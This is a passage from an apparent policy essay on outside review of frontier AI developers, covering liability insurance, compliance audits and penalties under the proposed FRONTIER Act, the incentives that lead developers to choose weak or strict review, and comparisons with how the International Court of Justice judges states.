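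Weil accepts that insurance alone can't deal with the most extreme risks. He suggests requiring developers to share the cost of one another's catastrophes, having government help with losses above a certain level, and keeping some public oversight. He also argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better security against theft, would reduce the extreme risks too. This is plausible for security but less so for a danger that causes no small losses first. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to work better for harm from the use of AI systems than for the highly uncertain risks of developing them.

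An insurer might also keep its findings secret, since a competitor could use them to offer the developer a better price. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He says Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require insurance, but the bill as introduced does not.

### Checking developers against their own rules

A narrower approach is to ask an outsider only whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Illinois will require this from 2028, and Anthropic has promised a yearly review of this type. The FRONTIER Act would require annual compliance audits of a wider group, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Policy Gradients presents this audit and the licensed verifiers as complementary, because the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough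 and the auditor checks whether the company follows it.

Compliance reviews leave less room for argument because the auditor doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is. But if the developer in the example had made only vague promises about testing, the dangerous fault might not violate them.

The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for developers to avoid unwelcome findings by promising less. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

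### Would stricter review drive developers away?

Whether a developer volunteers for strict review depends partly on what it expects the reviewer to find. In another invented example, a weak review is worth 3 to the developer in good publicity. A strict review is worth 8 because customers trust it more, but the developer loses 50 if the reviewer publishes a serious fault. With a 20% chance of a serious fault, strict review is worth 8 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average, which is less than the weak review is worth.

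| Chance of a serious fault | Value of strict review | Choice if review is voluntary | Choice if refusing strict review costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | Strict review | Strict review |
| 20% | −2 | Weak review | Strict review |
| 50% | −17 | Weak review | Pay the penalty |

Strict voluntary review therefore tends to attract the developers that need it least. A legal penalty for refusing brings in more developers, but the one most likely to have a serious fault still refuses.

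A law can provide for court orders as well as fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused to hire a verifier or give it access could owe up to $1 million a day. Over a year that is $365 million, only 0.7% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. But the attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, and defying a court order is far more dangerous than paying a fine.

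A developer could not easily escape such a law by relocating. Tesla could leave Delaware's courts by incorporating in Texas, but the FRONTIER Act would cover any developer operating in American commerce, wherever it is based. To avoid the law entirely, a company would have to give up American customers. It would probably try to change the law first, much as companies leaving Delaware helped bring about a change there. A developer could also accept the review but write down less about its doubts, leaving the reviewer less to find.

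The argument that strict review drives developers away is strong for voluntary schemes and much weaker for laws. Legislators still have reason to avoid rules so burdensome that developers unite against them. According to Saxena, the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo said in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates supported outside audits. That support may end the first time an audit delays an important product.

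### How similar are AI developers to states?

The biggest difference between reviewing firms and judging states is that a legislature can compel a firm to accept review, whereas a state must normally consent to an international court's jurisdiction. The experience of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) is therefore most relevant to voluntary reviews, from which a developer can withdraw, as Colombia did from the Pact of Bogotá. Compulsory audits are more like pollution inspections.

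There are also far fewer leading AI developers than states. The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, describing its targets as a "handful of companies". Their small number makes them easier to supervise, but it also makes each one more important to its reviewers. The ICJ's judges keep their jobs when a state withdraws, whereas a small evaluator might have to lay off staff after losing one developer.

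A reviewer also depends on the developer for its evidence. The ICJ was able to decide Nicaragua's case without the United States because Nicaragua could describe the mines and the fighting. An evaluator shut out of a developer's offices can still test the public chatbot, but can't examine unreleased models or internal records. Refusing to take part therefore works better for a developer than for a state. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators usually get a few weeks at most, and often only days, so even a short delay can ruin a review.

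Secrecy is also a more serious problem for AI safety review than for a court ruling on a sea boundary. States sometimes withhold military evidence from courts, but a court can safely publish its whole judgment about a sea boundary. A report on an AI model's safeguards often needs redactions, and someone other than the developer should check whether they go too far.

Finally, AI models change much faster than courts decide cases. Colombia's boundary did not move during years of litigation. Ball noted in 2025 that developers were already updating their models almost weekly, so a chatbot tested in March might be gone by September, when the notice period in the example ends. He recommends regulating the company instead of the model. A reviewer could then report that the company missed the fault because it tested too little, a problem that would remain after the chatbot was gone.
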